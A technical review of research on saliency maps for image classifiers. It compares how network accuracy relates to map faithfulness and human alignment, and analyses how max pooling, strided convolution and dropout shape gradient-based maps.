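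They are also a weak test of accuracy itself, because nearly all the networks performed equally well on the COVID-19 and pet pictures. Where performance clearly differed, the results are mixed. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had a loss of 0.01 on the pet pictures, against 0.17 for one trained from scratch, and it had the best maps in seven of ten comparisons. That fits the Waikato hypothesis, but two vision transformers with equally low losses had no such advantage. Over all 60 tests of pretraining, the pretrained network did better in 15, and the one trained from scratch matched or beat it in another 15.

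*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) looked at single images instead of whole networks. It studied networks that predict how authentic people find a picture, and found only a weak, non-significant correlation between the consistency of an image's maps and the error in the prediction.

### Accuracy and agreement with people

By far the largest comparison is with human attention. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested 84 networks against data from ClickMe, a game in which people select the parts of a picture that help a partner recognize the object. For each network and image, they computed a plain gradient map and its rank correlation with the human map. Human maps from two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.66, so the researchers divided the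 networks' figures by this number to account for disagreement between people, and called the result alignment.

DenseNet-121 was the network most aligned with people, at 38 percent, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Alignment declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 percent, was only 22 percent aligned, the same as BagNet-33, which had an accuracy of 63 percent. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one blob, which lies near the center because objects usually do. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this blob did.

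Plain gradients are noisy, and Hesse and colleagues found their faithfulness low even for ResNet-50. Alignment could therefore have declined because gradients describe newer networks badly, even if what the networks use hasn't changed. An experiment without saliency maps makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which only part of the most important area was visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. They tested networks on the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the area appeared. More accurate networks again resembled people less. The test has a weakness, since a fragment of an animal on a scrambled background is very different from anything in ImageNet, and networks may differ in how well they classify such images.

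The researchers offer two explanations for the trend. The best networks may have overtaken people on ImageNet by using information that people don't. The researchers think it equally likely that the networks exploit shortcuts in the dataset, such as backgrounds that correlate with certain labels. Under the first explanation, low alignment would not be a flaw, because a faithful map of a better network should look less human. Under the second, it would be a sign that the network relies on shortcuts.

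Whatever the cause, Fel and colleagues showed that the trend is reversible. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_i\big\|\big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+-\big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+\big\|_2+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map for the same image. $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$th of several resolutions, $z$ rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the positive part, so only areas of above-average importance count. $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the last term penalizes large weights $\theta_j$. Training with this loss raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7 to 72.6 percent and its accuracy by 4 percent. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNet-B0's alignment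 rose a lot and its accuracy very little.

The penalty directly rewards alignment on gradient maps, so high alignment there is weak evidence by itself that the network works differently. The speeded animal test is more persuasive because the harmonized networks also became more humanlike on it, which the loss did not require. The researchers checked that their training recipe without the penalty only matched published results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They report no such check for the transformer, so part of its accuracy gain may come from the recipe.

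The later doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) restates the result and adds a second way to get human-like maps, by restricting training to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than their input does. The thesis links this kind of robustness to explanations that agree with people, which fits the clearer gradient maps that Nourelahi and colleagues saw after adversarial training.

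In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer so that its attention matched where people look in photographs. Agreement with human gaze improved on all five measures, and by more than in a control network trained on mismatched gaze maps. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and unusual images. When Knights applied an equivalent procedure to ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM in place of attention, the correlation with human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to such tuning because their attention is separate from the layers that store learned knowledge. But Fel and colleagues' harmonizer worked on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so convolutional networks can evidently learn human-like maps without losing accuracy. The procedure may explain the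 difference, since Fel and colleagues trained all the weights and kept the classification loss throughout.

### Why the answers differ

The four main comparisons differ both in the networks they include and in what they mean by a good map:

| Study | Networks | Accuracy range (%) | A good map... | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, birds | 7 | 50–77 | Has high scores inside the bird's box | Positive with AlexNet, unclear without |
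| Nourelahi and colleagues | 12 | 40–77 | Locates the object | None |
| Hesse and colleagues | 11 | 68–83 | Predicts the effect of deleting a patch | Negative |
| Fel and colleagues | 84 | Up to 86 | Matches the parts people select | Negative beyond DenseNet-121 |

Some networks appear in more than one study, and how well they do depends heavily on how map quality is defined. VGG-11 had some of the worst maps on the birds, with an AUC of 0.522 for plain gradients against 0.687 for ResNet-50. In the faithfulness test, VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-50. The comparison is loose because the VGG depths and the images differ, but a network can plausibly have maps that describe it well and still miss much of the bird. The contrast is starker for BagNet-33, whose own built-in maps have the highest IDSDS of all, while its plain gradients have an alignment of just 22 percent. A negative result for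 faithfulness and a positive one for plausibility could therefore both be true.

Much of the disagreement among studies that measure the same kind of thing comes from their choice of networks. Without AlexNet, the bird data show no clear relation between accuracy and localization, as Nourelahi and colleagues also found. Their set includes adversarially trained networks, which have low accuracy but localize well and would weaken any positive trend.

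The range of networks studied also matters. The seven Waikato networks date from 2012 to 2017, and the most accurate of them include a DenseNet. In the ClickMe data, the decline begins after DenseNet-121. If agreement with people first rises with accuracy and then falls, studies of older networks will show mostly the rise and studies of recent ones mostly the fall. The positive tree correlations would fit this pattern, although with only seven networks and 108 test photographs, they may be due to chance.

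These comparisons never vary accuracy by itself, and no choice of definition or networks can fix that. The more accurate networks in these studies are also deeper, newer, or trained on different images, and any of those differences could change their maps. When researchers did intervene, accuracy and map quality did not consistently change together. The harmonizer raised both accuracy and alignment. Adversarial training lowered accuracy but improved localization, removing batch normalization slightly lowered accuracy but improved faithfulness, and gaze tuning changed a transformer's attention without changing its accuracy. An engineer who knows only that one network is five points more accurate than another can't tell from these results which has the more faithful maps.

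## How max pooling changes a saliency map

Max pooling is easier to study than a whole network because it has no weights to learn and its effect on a gradient is simple to calculate. Several research groups attribute much of the speckle in gradient maps to max pooling and strided convolution, in which a filter moves two or more pixels at a time.

### Where the gradient goes

Suppose a pooling window holds $n$ values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a gradient $G$ arrives at its output during the backward pass. The share $g_i$ that reaches each unit is

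$$\text{max pooling: }\;g_i=\begin{cases}G&\text{if }x_i\text{ is the largest}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad\text{average pooling: }\;g_i=\frac{G}{n}.$$

Methods that pass back relevance instead of gradients often use the same routing. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) uses it for a network that classifies videos.

The table shows an example in which a gradient of 1 reaches a pooling window with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Deleting a unit means setting it to zero.

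| Unit | Gradient, average pooling | Gradient, max pooling | Drop in the maximum if deleted | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose a pooling window contains four units with activations 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. With max pooling, the first unit gets the whole gradient, yet deleting it lowers the output by only 0.1, because 0.8 becomes the maximum. Input times gradient gives that unit a score of 0.9, nine times the actual drop. With average pooling, input times gradient gives the four units scores of 0.225, 0.2, 0.025 and 0.05, which equal the drops caused by deleting each one.

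The max-pooling gradient is still correct for small changes. Lowering the first unit by 0.05 lowers the output by 0.05, but this holds only until the first unit falls below the second, which is 0.1 lower here. The second unit (0.8) scores zero in the deletion column only because the first (0.9) is still there, a common limitation of deleting one unit at a time.

The last column follows the proportional redistribution rule, which shares out the incoming relevance $R$ according to the units' values:

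$$R_i=\frac{x_i}{\sum_{j}x_j}\,R$$

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives this rule by writing the pooled value as the sum of the values in the window, multiplied by a ratio that is treated as constant. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/2.0, or 0.45. It stays the same if the units' values are swapped or all doubled. But deleting the first unit raises it to 0.8/1.1, or 0.73, so the assumption fails for the kind of change a deletion test makes.

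The shares still look reasonable. They are close to the 51, 40, 3 and 6 percent of the output given by the Shapley value, which averages each unit's effect over every order of adding the units. This match is partly luck. For a window of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the proportional rule gives the largest unit 50 percent, while the Shapley value gives it 75 percent.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) found that their method, RectGrad, produced rough maps, so they used the proportional rule for the backward pass through max pooling. This made the maps smoother and could not change the network's predictions, because the forward pass stayed the same.

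### A jump at each pooling layer

A saliency map has high spatial frequencies if its scores change sharply from one pixel to the next. Max pooling should add high frequencies. If every 2 × 2 window receives the same gradient, average pooling passes back the same value everywhere, while max pooling passes back one nonzero value and three zeros per window.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the fine detail in saliency maps from networks trained on ImageNet. They took the Fourier transform of each map, which separates coarse patterns (low frequencies) from fine ones (high frequencies), and averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and 1,000 images. Then they fitted a straight line to these averages. A steep downward slope means the maps have little fine detail, and a slope near zero means they have a lot.

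As the gradient of a ResNet-50 was traced from the output back toward the image, the slope jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed about the same within each block. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so the jumps don't depend on anything the network has learned. The slopes were clearly lower with average pooling.

That last comparison doesn't isolate max pooling, because ResNet-50 also shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, and the modified network replaced those too. VGG-16 is a better test because all its convolutions have a stride of 1. Its fine detail also rose sharply at each max-pooling layer, with or without training, and average pooling reduced it to below the level after the convolutions. Moving the max-pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also reduced fine detail, while moving it four pixels at a time made little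 further difference. So part of the effect comes from skipping positions rather than from taking a maximum.

Muzellec and colleagues also found more fine detail in gradient-based maps than in those of removal methods such as RISE, with Grad-CAM in between. This comparison is weaker evidence about the networks, because RISE hides large, smooth regions and could hardly produce a speckled map for any network.

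Max pooling can't be the only source of such patterns, because vision transformers have no max pooling and their maps still contain artifacts. *DAVE* (2026) averages over slightly altered copies of the input to suppress high-frequency artifacts in transformer maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that the texture of gradient maps for Swin, a transformer that processes an image in local windows, lines up with those windows, though this was judged by eye and not measured.

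Differentiation may also contribute to the speckle. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. For example, the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, whose amplitude grows with $\omega$. However, $\omega$ describes how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, whereas Muzellec and colleagues measured how scores vary across the image. The theorem would account for speckle only if the output oscillated independently in response to neighboring pixels.

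### Filtering the gradient

If the fine detail is noise, removing it should improve the maps. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient and passes the rest to the user's chosen saliency method. For each combination of network and method, they tried many cut-offs on 1,280 images and kept the one with the best faithfulness score, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. For input times gradient on one ResNet-50 example, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered, so only coarse structure remained.

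These are the scores for ResNet-50 on 1,280 other images:

| Method | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

RISE scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds. Filtering did not change which methods passed the randomization test. The gains from filtering were mostly smaller on a vision transformer, which fits the pooling explanation. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered the Integrated Gradients score from 0.11 to 0.07.

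The choice of cut-off favors the filtered maps, because the tuning and the evaluation used the same score, though on different images. A second measure, which correlates a map's scores with the effect of hiding random sets of pixels, barely changed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in that measure, which gave random scattered maps 0.31 and random smooth blobs 0.14.

Their faithfulness score has a similar bias. In the same control experiment, the maps of randomly scattered dots had a deletion score of 0.138, where lower is better. This was almost as good as the plain gradient's 0.127, while the blobs had 0.205.

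When they repeated the evaluation with noise as the fill, the gain from filtering came almost entirely from insertion. The plain gradient's insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Only one of the seven methods they filtered, Integrated Gradients, improved on deletion. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the insertion gain, since random blobs scored hardly better on insertion than random dots (0.187 against 0.179). The filtered maps must have had their smooth patches in useful places. This is evidence that FORGrad made the maps better at one task, but it doesn't show that what the filter removed was false.

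Later work has accepted this explanation more readily than the proposed fix, FORGrad. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats that pooling is the likely reason gradient methods perform poorly on convolutional networks, and includes FORGrad in its comparison. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that FORGrad uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress fine detail, even where an edge might matter to the network.

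### Checkerboards from strided convolution

Strided convolution leaves a more regular pattern than max pooling. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example, in which a 2 × 2 filter moves two pixels at a time. For the sum of all its outputs, the gradient on a 4 × 4 image is

$$k=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\nabla=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

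The convolution multiplies each pixel by only one of the four weights, depending on the pixel's position. With a stride of 1, it would multiply every pixel away from the border by each of the four in turn, and each such pixel's gradient would be 2.

Some filters also cover certain pixels more often than others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out that this happens whenever the stride doesn't divide the filter's width. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, the ratio grows to four to one. A network could learn weights that cancel the imbalance, but this is difficult in practice. The paper attributes a second, less organized pattern to max pooling.

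The proportional rule leaves traces of a stride in the saliency map. Montavon and colleagues used the rule to map a photograph of a volcano for two networks, then enlarged part of each map. The grain of each map reflected the stride of the network's first layer, which was 4 in one network and 2 in the other.

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboard at its source by replacing each strided convolution after the first with a "surrogate" path, which consists of a stride-1 convolution, a smooth (bilinear) reduction in size, and another stride-1 convolution. They trained each path for ten epochs to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The surrogate for ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.05 percent, compared with 76.15 percent for the original, and its maps were visibly smoother.

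Herdt and colleagues computed these saliency maps at hidden layers using DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a baseline image. Averaged over the ImageNet networks, the surrogates scored 2.14 percent higher than the originals on insertion, where higher is better, but 11.8 percent higher on deletion, where lower is better. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may rely on fewer pixels, because striding makes some pixels count for more, while the surrogates rely on pixels more evenly. If so, each map reflects how its own network uses pixels, unevenly in the original and more evenly in the surrogate, even though the two networks are almost equally accurate.

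### How pooling helps DeconvNet redraw the image

Max pooling affects DeconvNet differently. Zeiler and Fergus introduced this method, which is closely related to guided backpropagation. Both methods block negative gradients at each ReLU, but DeconvNet ignores whether the forward input was positive.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed all three in a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, and with random weights throughout. Consider one image patch $y$ and $N$ random filters $w_i$, whose entries have standard deviation $c$. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to the patch, each multiplied by a positive number that has nothing to do with $y$. The average of those filters, counting the others as zero, is

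$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathbb 1[w_i^\top y>0]\;\approx\;\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Random filters point in every direction. Those that respond positively to $y$ all have a positive component along it, and their other components cancel, so their average points along $y$. The map therefore reproduces every patch, and together the patches form an approximate copy of the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Because the filters are small, a realistic number of them is enough. DeconvNet leaves out the forward condition, so it averages all the filters, which cancel completely and leave only noise. The plain gradient also gives noise, because its multipliers are negative as often as positive.

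When a max-pooling layer follows the ReLU, DeconvNet sends the gradient to the largest response in each window. The ReLU has already set negative responses to zero, so the largest response is positive unless the whole window is zero. Max pooling therefore has much of the effect of the forward condition that DeconvNet lacks, and DeconvNet begins to copy the image as guided backpropagation does.

The proof assumes that, "with high probability", a unit wins the max pooling if and only if it is positive, which is convincing in only one direction. If each of four pooled units has an independent 50 percent chance of being positive, none is positive only one time in 16, so the winner is nearly always positive. But on average two of the four are positive and at most one can win, so about half the positive units lose. This probably matters little, because the winners' filters tend to align with their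 patches anyway. Nie and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of exception. They conclude that DeconvNet can never recover the image perfectly, and suggest that this causes the odd texture in its maps.

Their experiments support the argument. Applied to a photograph of a tabby cat and a network with random weights, DeconvNet produced noise when the network had no max pooling and a recognizable cat when it did. Max pooling did not change the character of the other two methods' maps.

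The extension to trained networks is less rigorous. It rests partly on the observation that two randomly chosen units of VGG-16 have similarly distributed incoming weights. But the prediction held for trained networks too. When a picture of a panda was altered slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", the plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Across 10,000 images, switching the class to be explained also changed the plain gradient map far more than the other two.

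### Three effects of changing the layer

An engineer who replaces max pooling may change the backward calculation, what the network learns, and its accuracy. Few experiments separate these effects.

The proportional rule and FORGrad change only the backward calculation. Another of Herdt and colleagues' methods does the same. It shifts the gradient from each strided convolution by up to one pixel in each direction and averages the four copies. The predictions don't change, so accuracy can't be used to judge the new map. The new map was 0.84 percent better than the original on insertion and 16.2 percent worse on deletion.

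Making the same change in the forward pass alters the network. When Herdt and colleagues averaged four shifted forward passes without retraining, ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.29 to 53.25 percent, while ResNet-50's fell by only about three points. A drop like this occurs because the weights no longer suit their layers, so it isn't evidence that the altered design is worse.

Retraining lets the network adapt, but then all three effects occur together. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) studied B-cos networks, whose maps come from the network's own calculation and had severe grid patterns. They replaced strided convolutions with versions that blur or filter the feature map before shrinking it, and fine-tuned the networks to detect pneumonia. With ResNet-50, the grids disappeared and the overlap between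 the maps and doctors' boxes rose from 4.7 percent to about 10. Accuracy went from 80.5 percent to between 79 and 80, which is within the variation between runs.

Even there, the maps did not improve in every respect, since the share of positive evidence that fell inside the boxes dropped from 24.1 percent to about 21. The loss in performance depends on the filter and the task. On a second dataset, with 14 possible findings, one of the two filters reduced the share of findings that a B-cos ConvNeXt detected from 44.8 to 31.5 percent.

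There is less evidence about max pooling itself. Muzellec and colleagues compare the gradients of networks with max and average pooling, but not their accuracy. The fine pattern appears in untrained networks, so it doesn't depend on learning, but we can't conclude from this whether a network trained with average pooling would also use different parts of the image.

### Noise, or an accurate report?

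The speckle accurately shows the network's sensitivity to each pixel, because a gradient is an exact derivative. If one pixel has a higher score than its neighbor, a tiny change to that pixel moves the logit more. Odena and colleagues accept this, but criticize the network itself because some pixels affect its output far more than others for no good reason. They suspected that this might make networks easier to fool with small alterations, but had not tested it.

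Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, provide indirect support. Aliasing occurs when a layer samples a pattern too coarsely to represent it. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, a layer that samples every second pixel gets only ones, or only zeros if the row shifts by one pixel. An attacker can alter just the pixels that the layer samples. Both strided convolution and max pooling allow aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that a trained classifier doesn't prevent aliasing, although it could in principle learn the filters to do so.

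Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reduced aliasing by blurring feature maps before shrinking them and by modifying the ReLUs. Their classifiers were more robust to small adversarial changes, even without adversarial training. Some of the sensitivity to fine patterns was therefore a real property of the networks. They did not examine saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the speckle comes from this sensitivity.

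Muzellec and colleagues argue that the high frequencies carry little information, because a filtered gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the image almost as well as the full gradient does. But this must depend on the change. The filtered gradient is as accurate as the full one for smooth changes, but much less accurate for changes that vary from pixel to pixel. Suppose four neighboring pixels have gradients of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and filtering turns them all into 0.5. If all four pixels brighten by 0.1, both versions predict a rise of 0.2. If only the first and third brighten by 0.1, the full gradient still correctly predicts 0.2, but the filtered one predicts 0.1.

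Kim and colleagues, who developed RectGrad, tried to show directly that gradient maps can be unfaithful. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random values and trained a network on these images. The patch was useless for the task, yet the gradient maps gave it nonzero scores. The experiment shows that a map can highlight uninformative pixels, but not that the map is wrong. In the version they used for measurements, every image had the same patch, so nothing in training pushed the network to become insensitive to it. If changing the patch would change the network's logits, a faithful map should give the patch nonzero scores. Replacing the patch and recording the logits would have shown whether this was the case.

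*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects learned features or the limits of the method. For max pooling, the window of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 suggests that the answer depends on the size of the change being considered. Someone who wants to know how an attacker could fool a network with tiny changes needs the fine detail, because it describes how the network responds to them. The same detail is mostly noise to a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on a lesion, because that question is about a much larger change.

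## How dropout changes a saliency map

Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, so it can affect a saliency map only through the weights the network learned while dropout was on. A max-pooling layer, by contrast, stays active during the saliency computation and affects the map directly.

During training, a dropout layer multiplies each value $x_i$ by a random mask $m_i$ and rescales the result:

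$$\tilde x_i=\frac{m_i}{1-p}\,x_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }p\\1&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}$$

At a dropout rate of $p=0.5$, an activation of 3 becomes 0 half the time and 6 the other half, so its average is still 3. With dropout off, the layer passes on the 3 unchanged. Its derivative is then 1, so the gradient also passes back through the layer unchanged. *Towards Dropout Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wu and Gu, 2015) describes an older version that doesn't rescale activations during training and instead multiplies the weights by $1-p$ at test time. In both versions, one run of the full network approximates the average prediction of all the thinned networks that the masks could produce.

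Wu and Gu also tried dropping units just before max pooling. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the pooling layer outputs the largest unit in a window half the time, the second largest a quarter of the time, and so on. At test time they replaced the maximum with a sum weighted by these probabilities. For the window of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the units would receive 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.125 of the gradient, whereas ordinary max pooling sends all of it to the first unit. Wu and Gu wanted higher accuracy, but their method would probably also make gradient maps smoother.

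### Weaker interactions

An interaction is an effect that depends on several inputs together, such as the product $x_1x_2$. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, argue that dropout mainly suppresses interactions among many inputs. If dropout acts on the inputs, all $k$ members of a group survive with probability $(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.5$ that is 50 percent for a single input, 25 percent for a pair, 12.5 percent for three and 6.25 percent for four. They split a function into parts $f_u$, each of which depends jointly on one group $u$ of inputs, and prove that without rescaling the average output under dropout is

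$$\mathbb E\big[F(x\odot m)\big]=\sum_u(1-p)^{|u|}f_u(x_u)$$

if every part is a product that vanishes when one of its inputs is zero. Other kinds of interaction add a correction term.

Rescaling might seem to undo this, since a product of four inputs is 16 times too large on the rare occasions when all four survive. But the learned weight still shrinks. Suppose the correct output is $y=x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and the network can adjust only the coefficient $\theta$ in $\theta\,\tilde x_1\tilde x_2\tilde x_3\tilde x_4$. The squared error is smallest at

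$$\theta=\frac{\mathbb E[\tilde x_1\tilde x_2\tilde x_3\tilde x_4\,y]}{\mathbb E[(\tilde x_1\tilde x_2\tilde x_3\tilde x_4)^2]}=\frac{\mathbb E[y^2]}{16\,\mathbb E[y^2]}=\frac1{16},$$

which is $(1-p)^4$ again. Once dropout is off, this network produces a sixteenth of the true interaction. The same calculation for a single input gives a half.

Lengerich and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with 25 random inputs and a target of pure noise, so any effect the networks learned was spurious. Dropout shrank these effects, most of all the interactions among many inputs. This is a disadvantage when an interaction is real. They gave a dataset of news documents a new class that a network could recognize only by combining $k$ extra inputs, and the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for $k=1$ to 0.125 for $k=3$.

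This should help saliency maps, because they give each pixel a single score and so can't represent interactions between pixels. The argument is weaker for convolutional networks, because engineers mostly apply dropout to the fully connected layers near the output, where $k$ counts hidden units instead of pixels. Each of those units can still depend on a complicated combination of pixels, and dropout above it doesn't prevent that.

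### What hidden units respond to

Two studies compared the units inside networks trained with and without dropout. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used pictures labeled with concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colors, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the places with the strongest 0.5 percent of responses and measured their overlap with every labeled concept. If the shared area was more than 4 percent of the combined area, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

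AlexNet was trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene, with and without dropout in its fully connected layers. Without dropout, its last convolutional layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2 percent rather than 50.0 percent. Three more networks trained with dropout from different random starting weights had nearly the same accuracy as the first and similar numbers of detectors, so the difference is probably not due to chance, although only one network was trained without dropout. The dropout was in layers above the measured units, so it must have changed those units through the gradients during training.

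A network's detectors can change without changing its saliency maps. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues mixed a layer's units with a random rotation, which removed 80 percent of the distinct concepts detected. If the next layer reverses the rotation, every logit and every pixel-gradient map stays the same.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured units without a list of concepts. They collected the image patches that activated each unit most and used a separate vision model to judge how similar the patches were. Clarity is the average similarity among one unit's patches. Redundancy is the similarity between a unit and its nearest counterpart in the same layer, averaged over all units. They trained four networks on a small part of ImageNet, with and without 40 percent dropout:

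| Network | Clarity without dropout (%) | Clarity with dropout (%) | Redundancy without dropout (%) | Redundancy with dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.5 | 39.6 | 79.1 | 81.6 |

Dropout hardly affected the ResNets, but it made the units of the VGG networks clearer and more redundant. One unit of the VGG-13 without dropout responded to feathers and sunsets, while the most similar unit in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. The redundancy is expected, because a network that loses 40 percent of its units at every step needs other units that can do the same work. Dreyer and colleagues caution that units with similar patches may have different functions. For example, units for the stripes of a zebra and of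 a striped fish look alike on this measure, but a network that distinguishes the two animals can't use one unit in place of the other.

### Dropping the units that matter most

Ordinary dropout picks its units blindly. Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a saliency method to pick them instead. They had watched the Grad-CAM maps of a VGG-11 during training. Early on, the maps covered whole objects. Later they shrank to small details, while the gap between training and test performance grew. (Jia and colleagues had found that maps usually improved during training. Both can be true, because a map that shrinks to a bird's head still has its highest scores inside the bird's box.)

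Their method, saliency-guided dropout or SGDrop, first runs the image through the convolutional layers to get the final feature map $z$. It scores every unit in $z$ for the correct class $c$ by

$$A(z,c)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla_zS_c(z)\odot z\big),$$

which is input times gradient with the negative scores removed. It then sets the top 1 percent of units to zero, about 250 out of 25,000 in VGG-16, and trains the network to classify the image without them. To keep training stable, it takes the scores from a slowly updated copy of the network whose weights are a running average.

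Bertoin and colleagues compared the maps of three VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet:

| Training | Share of the map above half its maximum | Box matches the object | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| SGDrop | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The second measure is the share of images that pass essentially the same box-overlap test that Nourelahi and colleagues used, and the third comes from Fel and colleagues' work on human attention. Ordinary dropout made the maps slightly broader and more plausible, and SGDrop changed them a great deal. The first two measures are related, since a map with only a tiny bright spot usually gives a box that is too small. SGDrop also trains the network directly against narrow maps, so the broad maps are partly by design. There is some sign that SGDrop changed the network more widely,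 because the share of active units in the last convolutional layer was 0.58 with SGDrop, 0.13 with ordinary dropout and 0.09 with no dropout.

Accuracy rose a lot for VGG-16 and less for ResNet-50. Imagenette and Imagewoof are ten-class subsets of ImageNet, and the other three datasets contain aerial and satellite images. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | VGG-16, no dropout | VGG-16, ordinary dropout | VGG-16, SGDrop | ResNet-50, no dropout | ResNet-50, SGDrop |
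|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 67.2 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Imagewoof | 43.7 | 38.9 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 53.6 |
| RSICD | 55.6 | 58.4 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| RESISC45 | 59.3 | 68.1 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| PatternNet | 90.4 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.6 |

These networks were trained on images that were resized but not otherwise augmented, which probably left more overfitting to correct than usual. On the full ImageNet dataset, SGDrop still helped VGG-16 markedly but made no significant difference to ResNet-50.

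The table of map measures doesn't show whether broader maps explain the network better, because it measures spread and plausibility, not faithfulness. If the VGG-16 without dropout did rely on a small detail, its narrow map was correct.

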